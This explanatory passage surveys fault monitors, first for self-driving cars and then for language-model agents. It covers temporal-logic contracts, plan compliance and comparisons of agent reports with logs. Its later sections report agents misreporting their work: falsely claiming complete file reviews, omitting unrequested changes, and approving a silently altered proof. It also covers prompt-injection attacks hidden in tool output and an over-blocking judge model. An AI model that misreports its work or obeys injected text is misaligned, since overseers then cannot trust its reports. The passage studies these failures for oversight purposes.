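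After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-road, and no longer delayed braking. Uber then simulated the accident with a newer version. That version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and stopped the car from hitting her. This is the company's own simulation, and because several things had changed at once, it can't show which change made the difference. (The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety practices contributing.)

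ADE was right that contradictory labels at one location are still evidence that something is there, and Uber's decision to keep an object's positions follows the same principle. But ADE's diagnosis named the wrong sensor. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, Gilpin and Ilievski write that the car relied on one kind of information rather than combining several, and that it dismissed the lidar's detection as a false alarm. The NTSB, however, found that the software combined lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects, and that it tracked the woman until the crash. Both explanations sound plausible, and a reader can find their errors only by checking them against the car's own records.

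### Errors planted in real driving data

Gilpin also tested ADE on nuScenes, a public data set from cars driven in Boston and Singapore. It lists the type, size and position of each object around the car. Its makers had carefully corrected these entries, leaving no mistakes for ADE to find, so Gilpin added some. In each snapshot, a program altered the entries for about half of the objects by changing either the label, for example from "pedestrian" to "traffic cone", or the recorded size. The figures below are averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

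| How ADE settled conflicts | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer: report every error that a monitor finds | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one arbitrarily chosen subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the passenger-safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

When the synthesizer used the safety priority, ADE missed less than a quarter as many errors as it did without a synthesizer, and it raised fewer false alarms. Even an arbitrary preference for one subsystem was better than reporting everything.

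The percentages in each row add up to 100, so the false positives and false negatives are shares of all the objects. If half the objects were altered, the safety setting caught about 97% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged nearly 10% of the rest. That false-alarm rate would be a problem in a car, where most labels are presumably right. If a detector got one label in a hundred wrong, then out of 10,000 labels ADE would catch about 97 of the 100 mistakes but also flag about 950 correct labels. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Uber introduced its braking delay because of false alarms, so a monitor that produced this many would probably soon be switched off.

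The score also depends on how the errors were made. Gilpin changed sizes by a random amount of up to two standard deviations, which keeps most of them within the normal range for that kind of object. This makes the test harder, and Gilpin notes that ADE would make almost no mistakes if the changes were much larger. But the random amount could also be close to zero, so ADE may have missed some changes that were too small to count as errors.

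Real detectors also fail in ways that random changes don't reproduce. They may do worse in fog or at night, and they can mislabel the same object for several seconds, whereas Gilpin altered only single snapshots. Gilpin looked for real mistakes by the detectors that scored best on nuScenes, but most of those detectors were not open source, and none of the available pretrained models suited the task.

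*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) did use a real detector, on another public driving data set called KITTI. Its monitors looked for objects in unexpected places and objects with the wrong label, and they filtered out the problematic outputs 84% of the time. This figure can't be compared directly with ADE's 93.5%, because the errors were different, but it is better evidence of how a monitor handles mistakes that a neural network actually makes. One of the paper's methods is also relevant to Tempe. Ordinary tracking programs link an object in one frame to an object in the next only if both have the same label. This monitor ignores the label when linking objects, so it can follow an object whose label keeps changing.

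ADE can also find an error and recommend the wrong response, as its own sample output shows. When the program had relabelled an adult pedestrian as a traffic cone, ADE correctly reported that the object was too tall for a cone. It then concluded that the car should ignore objects detected on that side, although the pedestrian was really there. In the Tempe simulation, a second subsystem still detected something to avoid. Without a second subsystem, discounting an unreasonable label can lead the car to ignore a person.

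### Learning that red may follow green

Writing rules by hand is slow, and no list will cover every situation. Gilpin therefore tried to make the monitor learn new rules from its own error reports. The test used a small robot car that drove past coloured cones, which stood for traffic lights. The monitor logged an error whenever the colours appeared in an unexpected order.

A separate program then read the log. It treated an error that appeared only once as an exception, but it could turn a repeated error into a new rule. To decide whether a repeated event was acceptable, it used sentiment analysis, which scores whether the words in a text sound positive or negative. Repeated events with a neutral or positive score became rules.

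In one log, the car passed a green cone and then a red one, with no yellow in between. The monitor reported "ERROR red appeared after green", and later reported it again. The sentiment score was zero, so the learner wrote a rule that made red after green comply with its "learned policy", and the monitor would accept that sequence from then on.

Gilpin counted this as a success. The robot drove 15 sequences three times each. Five were normal, five contained isolated errors, and five contained repeated errors. The learner added rules only for the repeated errors, as intended. But on a real road this behaviour could be dangerous. A yellow light gives drivers time to stop. If a faulty signal keeps skipping it, the fault will appear in the log repeatedly, and the learner will add a rule that treats it as normal.

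Seeing the same behavior repeatedly can't settle de Kleer and Williams's question of whether the object or the model is at fault, because a broken traffic light makes the same mistake every cycle. To answer the question, someone has to know what the light is for.

Sentiment analysis can't supply that knowledge. The tool gave "I saw a car run a red light" a neutral score. It scored "nothing good happened" as positive and "nothing bad happened" as negative, apparently because it scored the words "good" and "bad" without accounting for "nothing". Gilpin recognised part of the problem and gave the example of a car that often sees ambulances drive through red lights but should not learn that it may do the same. Gilpin concluded that, for real roads, a person would have to verify the new rules.

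A learned rule also makes it harder to check the car's conduct afterwards. If the monitor can relax its rules after detecting a violation, it may report no violations only because the behavior has become common. An auditor would need to know which rules applied at the time, when each one changed, and what evidence the change was based on.

### Finding other sources of common sense

Later researchers have kept the explicit check but tried to avoid relying on a small, hand-made rule set. Gilpin later published work on producing driving rules semi-automatically. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes related systems that use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. Suchan and colleagues used it to explain traffic scenes in which one object hides another. Such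 a system can infer, for instance, that a cyclist who disappears behind a parked van is probably still there. Unlike the mailbox monitor, it checks whether a whole sequence of observations makes sense.

Developers can also use the rules to test or train the neural network itself. Gilpin and Ilievski describe ROAD-R, a data set for testing whether a model's outputs satisfy explicit constraints about driving. They suggest turning such constraints into penalties during training, so that the network learns to avoid outputs that break them. This could reduce the number of absurd outputs, but it wouldn't explain the ones that remain. The network would also learn any mistakes in the constraints.

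A language model can replace the written rules. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model acts as the fault monitor for a car. It receives a list of the objects the car has observed and assesses whether each one could make the car do something unsafe. In one example, it flags a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light and drive on when it should stop. Gilpin's rules would probably miss this, because it is reasonable for a balloon to be green or to float in the air.

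The drawback is that the monitor is now a neural network too. In the hamburger example, anyone could follow the stored links and find the false one. A language model's verdict has no such links to follow, so anyone relying on the monitor has to test how often it is right.

It is also unclear how much the explanations help people in practice. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, notes that ADE had no user study. Gilpin's 100 raters judged only explanations from single monitors.

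By 2026, some driving models produced written reasoning along with a planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether the two agree. For example, if the model writes that it will stay in its lane, the planned path should stay in that lane. Language models judged the agreement, and human labels served as the correct answers. The results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a monitor raises false alarms or misses real inconsistencies.

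The form of the evidence made a large difference. Even Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 0.61 when it judged the path from raw coordinates, and it often mistook a car following a bend for one changing lanes. It scored 0.82 with a description of the path relative to the lanes, and Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model, scored 0.71 with the same kind of description. All the judges with lane descriptions also did better than a fixed-rule monitor.

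This result counts against fixed rules but supports the first stage of Gilpin's design, in which a program turns numbers into simple descriptions before anything judges them. A small model given a good description did better than a much stronger one given raw numbers. The monitors still made mistakes. In one case, human judges thought the reasoning and the path agreed, but monitors using Qwen3.5-4B, with or without the lane description, wrongly treated slight acceleration as an attempt to close the gap to the car ahead.

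## Obtaining testable expectations from a language-model agent

A driving monitor covers a narrow domain of lanes, traffic lights and moving objects. A language-model agent may issue a refund in one session and repair software in the next, so it is less clear where its monitor would get expectations.

The symbolic methods relied on three things their designers supplied: a fixed vocabulary, a description of correct behaviour, and separate parts that a program could identify as the cause of a failure. An agent's tool calls provide some of this, because each contains the name of a tool and named arguments. A call to a refund tool, for example, might contain a customer and an amount, and a program can test whether the amount exceeds a limit without interpreting any prose. Calls to a tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) are harder to check, because the single argument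 can be an entire program.

Correct behaviour is easier to describe for a tool than for a task. A delete command should remove the files specified and no others, whoever issues it, but nobody has a comparable description of how to tidy up a project well.

A monitor can separate the model from its scaffold, tools and surroundings. It may be able to determine that a tool returned bad data, or that the agent ignored good data, but not which part of the neural network was responsible, because the network has no labelled parts.

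An expectation for such an agent can come from at least four places. Here is how each might apply to deleting files:

| Source | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that people wrote | The agent deletes nothing outside the project folder | Test each call before it runs |
| The agent's plan | List the files, back them up, then delete the drafts | Compare the plan with the calls in the log |
| The agent's prediction of a result | Twelve named files will disappear | Compare the folder before and after |
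| The model's prediction of its own conduct | It would ask before deleting a user's file | Measure what it does over many trials |

### Rules that people write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. AgentSpec intercepts the agent just before each action to apply the rules.

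Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky requests. The agent tried to run Python code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. Many of the unflagged programs were also harmless, because the agent had not written the bug that the request called for. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same risks, so the test shows that rules can express known dangers, but not that they would catch new ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, using a tenth of the cases as examples, they caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases.

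Some rules depend on the order of calls. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. One policy requires an approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the monitor rejects the call before it runs. It then sends the agent a message that identifies the rule and can include the next action, such as checking the policy.

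The rule G(refund → F confirmation) says that every refund must eventually have a confirmation. The log of an unfinished session can't show that a refund broke this rule, because the confirmation may still come. The monitor has to wait until the session ends, or the rule's author has to set a deadline.

Each of these contracts also separates what the agent must do from what its surroundings must provide, such as valid authorization data from a policy service. A failure report then shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault. This restores a little of the diagnosis that is possible in a system built from separate parts.

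Xiao and colleagues compared their contracts with other ways of applying a written procedure, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Temporal contracts | 90% | 98% |

With a smaller model, the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%. This fits a distinction in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) between constraints that developers only state in the prompt, constraints that code checks, and constraints that an agent can't violate because it lacks the capability. Withholding a delete tool from an agent, for example, is the surest way to prevent the agent from using it.

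Some violations are minor. Xiao and colleagues also replayed customer-service runs by Claude 3.7 that had ended with the right result. In 97% to 99% of them, the agent had broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A simple count of violations would give this the same weight as an unapproved refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance for a similar system, but this shows only that its agents obeyed the specified constraints, not that those constraints were adequate.

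Some expectations need no policy because the call itself implies them. For example, a command to read a file only works if the file exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 coding-agent runs and found that 44% contained at least one call that relied on a false assumption. More than 85% of these calls involved mistakes about files or about the names and layout of Python code.

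The program StateMirror works out what an agent's call assumes and tests those assumptions in the live workspace before the call runs. In a test on 2,508 labelled actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its combined score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty calls. Agents corrected about 95% of faulty calls after receiving its feedback. When StateMirror can't determine whether an assumption holds, it lets the call through, so a call that gets no warning may still rest on a false assumption.

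### The agent's own plan

An agent can write a plan for a task that no rule-writer anticipated. But putting the plan in the prompt does not force the agent to follow it, and agents often do not.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out in an ordinary loop of taking an action and reading its result. A program matched each step of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could score occurred in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between.

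| Type of task | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 22% to 27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28% to 45% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 12% to 25% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42% to 68% |

Agents were usually less likely to follow longer plans. On the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed about half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven.

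These figures depend heavily on what counts as carrying out a step. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 household runs and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The program's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and their agreement with each other was only 0.35. If people can't agree on whether an agent followed its plan, the plan is too vague to be a good test.

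Broader steps seem easier to check. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of coding agents, most of which had instructions to follow a plan. The standard plan had four phases: explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Two people and a program labelled a sample of actions by phase, and their agreement was 0.99. (The sample used the first action of each phase in a run, which may have made the job easier.)

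They scored compliance by combining three numbers:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, and POC is the share that first occur in the right order. PPF falls when the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug at step 1 but didn't explore the code until step 5. Three of the four phases were still in order, so POC was 0.75. If PPC and PPF are both 1, the overall score is 0.91. A high overall score can therefore hide an important departure from the plan, so an investigator would need the three numbers separately.

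Compliance was higher overall in runs that fixed the bug, and reminding the agent of the plan every five steps reduced violations. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so a monitor that forced an agent to stick to its plan could do harm. It might be better to let the agent change the plan, as long as it records the new version before acting on it. An outsider could then tell whether the agent had changed its plan or departed from it without saying so.

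Another option is to have ordinary code carry out the plan's structure. Oota and colleagues did this with plans that divide a task into subgoals, and DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 84% of the household tasks, compared with 48% when the plan was only in the prompt. The code guarantees the order of the steps, so following that order is no longer evidence about the agent. Each step can still fail, so each needs its own check.

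### The predicted result of a call

An agent can make its beliefs testable by predicting what a call will do before making it. *EMPIRIC* (2026) applies this to robots. The agent attaches expected outcomes to each action in a plan, and by default the sequence stops if an expected outcome does not occur. Suppose the agent believes that two blocks are glued together and predicts that lifting one will move both. If they separate, their measured positions contradict that belief.

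*EvoBelief* (2026) has a language model write down an action's expected outcome, the change that should be observable, and any critical unknown. Afterwards the model reports whether the prediction matched what happened, but code decides whether that report counts as evidence for the agent's general rules about its environment. This precaution is sensible because a model may be too lenient when grading its own predictions.

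Vague predictions are a related problem because one like "The command will work" matches almost any result. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), one prompt has the model predict the next response from a tool or user. If the response is structured data, the model predicts only its format, not its values. This prediction is easier to make, but it would still match a refund of the wrong amount. The paper also reports that a language model judged predictions unreliably and could give high scores to meaningless ones. It is safer to ask for predictions that a program can compare exactly with the result.

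Exact predictions are hard, though. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the full state of a simulated system, a tool call, and the tool's code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the system's state. They almost always predicted the state correctly when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. For calls that made five changes, no model got more than 4% right.

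The predicted reply was often right even when the predicted state was wrong. For four of the models, this was true of 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions on calls that made three or more changes. A monitor that compared only the replies would have missed those errors.

This test was stricter than a monitor needs to be. It required the whole state to match, including details such as clock times that nobody could predict from the code. An agent might do much better if it had to predict only a few important effects. The main results are also for models without extended reasoning.

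An agent can also predict whether it will complete the whole task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on real outcomes can turn a weak agent's stated confidence into a reliable early signal. One failure doesn't refute a prediction of 77%, so a forum would need the results of many tasks to judge such estimates.

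### A file deletion from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the drafts from a folder called "reports" and keep everything else. The folder contains 40 files. The agent lists them, finds 12 drafts named "draft-01" to "draft-12", and proposes to delete every file whose name begins with "draft".

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The folder exists, and it has a backup from today |
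| Result of the precondition check | Both are true, so the call may run |
| Predicted result | The twelve named drafts disappear and the other 28 files remain |
| Observed result | Thirteen files disappear and 27 remain |
| Discrepancy | "drafting-rules.txt" is missing, but the prediction did not include it |

A monitor could then issue this message:

> 13 deletions were observed in "reports", but only 12 were expected. The unexpected deletion was "drafting-rules.txt". Further deletions are on hold. Restore this file from today's backup or ask the user whether to keep it.

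The precondition is the kind of test that StateMirror runs. *ToolGate* (2026) combines a test before a tool runs with another on its result. In this case the monitor could also have prevented the mistake by listing the files that the pattern matched and comparing them with the prediction before anything was deleted. For actions that are hard to undo, it makes sense to do as much of the comparison as possible before the call.

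The message shows a discrepancy but not its cause. The agent's pattern may have been too broad, or another program may have deleted the file at the same moment. As in the circuit, a further observation helps to choose between these explanations. Applying the pattern to the list of files in the backup would show that it matches "drafting-rules.txt", which makes the pattern the likely cause. But this check can't explain why the model wrote "draft" instead of "draft-", because the network has no parts that can be tested in the same way.

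The check also depends on the agent having understood the request. If the agent had mistaken the rules file for a thirteenth draft, it would have predicted thirteen deletions and observed thirteen. The monitor would have found nothing wrong, and the user would still have lost the file. An agent's own predictions can reveal that an action didn't do what the agent intended, but detecting a wrong intention requires an expectation from someone else.

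### What a model predicts about its own conduct

It would be useful if a model could also predict how it will behave in untested situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and breaking a company's policy. It covers nine language models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

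In one evaluation, a model answered exam questions and a user then insisted that a correct answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each exam subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measured rates and 0 means there is no linear relation.

When a model had only a description of the situation, asking it directly how often it would do something gave a correlation of +0.04. Presenting the choice as a conflict between two values gave +0.09. Asking which of two situations would make the behaviour more likely gave the highest correlation of the three, +0.22. When the model saw the exact test questions, the correlation for direct predictions rose to +0.24.

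Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general":

| Information given | Question about the model itself | Question about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| Exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The general question did at least as well. With the exact test questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves (+0.35) also did better than the model's own predictions. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from general knowledge about AI assistants. The models did behave differently, especially in the tests of company policy, so each had something specific to know about itself.

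On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' direct predictions about themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak reassurance.

These results have limits. In the evaluations with long interactions, even the models given the exact test material received only the opening situation, which makes prediction harder for any predictor. Some correlations also come from as few as seven situations.

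Other experiments have found more self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Those models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models trained to make choices using random weights, such as how much each feature of an option should count. The models' reports of those weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. However, the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could recall without observing its decision process.

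*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that observers (themselves language models) predicted a model's answers to similar questions better after seeing its explanation of one answer. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the observers' earlier accuracy and a perfect score. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of models' own explanations misled every observer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women swapped places.

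Some evidence on narrow questions is also negative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than at predicting other models'. This setting controls how random a model's output is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the results on privileged self-knowledge are mixed.

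The results may disagree partly because the models had to predict different things. Binder's experiment and the explanations concern single answers, and the explanations come from a model that has just answered a similar question. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. They suggest that a model may represent a property of one answer while computing it, but that no single computation contains the model's rate of giving in to users.

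Training a model on records of its behaviour doesn't easily teach it to predict what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training. An outside model given a record of a model's past behaviour predicted the rest of its behaviour better than the model itself did with the same record (+0.28 against +0.19), so an operator who has such a record may not need to ask the model.

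A model's forecast of its own actions can be inaccurate and still give the operator a useful expectation to check. If a model predicts that it would never delete a user's file without asking, and the log later shows that it did, the operator has a specific discrepancy to investigate.

### Goals that nobody can turn into a rule

Many requests have no result that a program can test. Suppose a user asks an agent to make some software easier to maintain. Someone can write rules for parts of the job, for example that the existing tests must still pass and that no files outside the project may change. But an agent could follow all of these rules and still leave the code harder to understand.

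*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that when developers can assume nothing about an agent, they need to check its finished work and keep the checker, human or automated, out of the agent's reach. For most work, the check is hand-written code, which can be wrong and so needs testing too. A bad check is worse when the goal is vague, because there may be no other definition of success to compare it with.

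Harm can also occur without a suspicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks that hide text in a tool's output to divert the agent. Their rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks the rules missed, the agent made no malicious call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others took effect through what it wrote to the user. Xiao and colleagues also left out customer-service rules that depended on facts in a database, because the tool calls alone couldn't show whether the agent had followed them.

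A language model could judge whether the software has become easier to maintain, but people would have to test the model's judgements. In the customer-service experiment, the judging model blocked so many legitimate actions that the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. The user can judge the software too, but may work out what "easier to maintain" should mean only after seeing the result. That judgement may be sound, but it can't serve as an expectation because nobody set it beforehand.

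## Comparing an agent's report with its log

An agent's final report contains claims that a reviewer can check, even when nobody could describe a good result beforehand. The reviewer compares the report with the log in four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims, because one sentence can combine a true claim with a false one.
2. Link each claim about an action to the log entry for that action, and each claim about a result to the check that verified it.
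3. Mark the claims that have no link.
4. Search the log for important actions that the report leaves out.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a student discount to an online shop. The agent plans to read the price settings, change the checkout code and run the tests. Afterwards it reports, "I updated the checkout code and ran the tests." The log has five entries:

| Entry | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
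| 1 | Open the price settings | Read |
| 2 | Open the checkout code | Read |
| 3 | Edit the checkout code | Write |
| 4 | Open the test file | Read |
| 5 | Edit the price settings | Write |

The first claim links to entry 3. The second has no link, because entry 4 records only that the agent opened the test file. The log contradicts the second claim if it is complete, but if entries might be missing, the claim is what Zhao calls undecidable.

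The last step finds entry 5, which shows that the agent changed the shop's price settings without reporting it. The developer would probably want to know about that change more than anything in the report.

### Finding the evidence behind a claim

Real sessions are much longer, so finding the links takes time. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that turns a session into a graph whose labelled arrows connect claims to the work behind them. The bottom layer consists of Trace Records, which the program copies from the session transcript. Evidence Nodes combine records that belong together, such as a command and its output, or represent an object such as a file or a chart. Workflow Nodes group Evidence Nodes into phases, such as inspecting, editing or validating.

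There are six kinds of arrow, called edges. In the discount example they could look like this:

| Edge | Example |
|---|---|
| frames | The developer's request sets the goal for the edit |
| uses | The edit takes the old checkout code as input |
| produces | The edit creates a new version of the code |
| informs | The contents of the price settings shape the edit |
| checked_by | A test run checks the new version |
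| supports | The test result justifies a claim that the code works |

The last two edges would be missing here because the agent never ran the tests. A reviewer tracing the edges back from the claim would soon notice the gap.

In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After the function passed its first tests, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing data, patched its own function and ran another test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered the original function and which covered the patch.

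A language model groups the records and draws the edges, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can make mistakes. They present two demonstrations but don't measure how often the edges are correct. A wrong "supports" edge could make a false claim look well founded, so reviewers need to open the underlying records, which the program lets them do.

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose more exact links between claims and evidence for agents that do research. The system would store each claim with its evidence, the value taken from that evidence, and the result of any check. Suppose a draft paper credits a new method with 4.2 extra percentage points of accuracy, when the logged results put the gain lower. A program could look up the logged value and mark the claim unsupported.

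A claim can also link to a real check that doesn't justify it. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims that users had challenged, and 69% of them overstated what the agent had achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program and reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. Another agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested only 100.

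The agent may also have tested a different version from the one it delivered. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A check supports a claim only if it tested the delivered version under the conditions the claim covers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent with the plugin should have reported the successful test and added that it had not checked startup in the real program.

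### Measuring 5,851 coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log reaches the report in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work, and other. This gives three lists. In the discount example they are:

- plan (P): read, write, execute
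- log (L): read, read, write, read, write
- report (R): write, execute

They then calculated four measures. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of types that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed.

| Measure | Formula | Discount example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to ÷ all log entries) | 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 |
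| Recoverability | F1 score for a list of actions guessed from the report alone | 0.29 |
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ length of P | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Repair | LCS(R, P) ÷ length of R − LCS(R, L) ÷ length of R | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.50 |

To measure recoverability, a language model reads only the report and lists the types of action it implies. Here it would presumably list one write and one execute. One of these two guesses would be right, giving a precision of 1/2, and the model would have found one of the five actions, giving a recall of 1/5. The F1 score combines these as 2 × (1/2 × 1/5) ÷ (1/2 + 1/5), or about 0.29.

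Repair compares the agent's report with both its plan and its log. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The value is positive here because the agent reported a test that it had planned but not run.

Across the real sessions, the average report mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions, and average recoverability was 0.20. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. An incomplete report is therefore normal and is only weak evidence that the work went badly.

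The 9% figure depends partly on how the study counts. Each claim can match only one action, so an agent that truthfully reports updating twelve files gets credit for one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With those numbers, omission can't fall below 93%, however good the report is.

Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps, and average divergence was 0.36. Divergence didn't predict whether the developer later changed the code, which fits the view that dropping a plan is often harmless.

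Repair was positive in 39% of sessions, and its median was zero. It rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports generally match what the agent did when it kept to its plan, but drift back toward the plan when it didn't.

Part of this pattern follows from the formula. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the log also contains anything the report shares with the plan, and repair can't be positive. The correlation held after the researchers controlled for the lengths of the three lists, but that doesn't remove this constraint. They could test the drift better by swapping reports between sessions at random and measuring how much of the correlation remained.

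The six types are also too broad to expose some false claims. Suppose the agent in the example had searched the test file with a shell command, so that entry 4 counted as "execute". Divergence and repair would both be zero, as if the agent had run the tests. Similarly, in the real session with the report "All tests pass", the text searches counted as executed commands. These measures can describe thousands of sessions, but to check whether one report is true, a reviewer still has to link its claims to the log one by one.

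Some claims are hard to link to the log even by hand. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reports with figures such as "added 62 new tests" where the log contained only a few edits and no action that could confirm the number.

### Claiming to have reviewed everything

A report that listed all 59 actions would be about as long as the log, so leaving most of them out is reasonable. Leaving actions out is less reasonable when the user asked for a complete job and the agent did only part of it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, using a set of tests called OverclaimBench.

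The agents had five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. In each task, they had to review a collection of files and report how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough to fit in each model's context window. Nobody broke the agents' tools or pressured the agents to claim success.

A program counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. This is a lenient test, since an agent could touch a file without reading most of it. Even so, agents failed to touch every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files. These are the results for some of the twelve models, as percentages of all their runs:

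| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it falsely claims complete coverage or doesn't disclose the gap. By this definition, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually didn't disclose the gap, so counting only false claims would have made it seem much more honest than it was.

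The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they hadn't. The false claims didn't cause the misses, but they kept users from knowing that the agents had left relevant lines unread.

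In a follow-up, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form without noting the change, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log would confirm that the model had opened the file, but not whether it had compared each line with what it expected to see.

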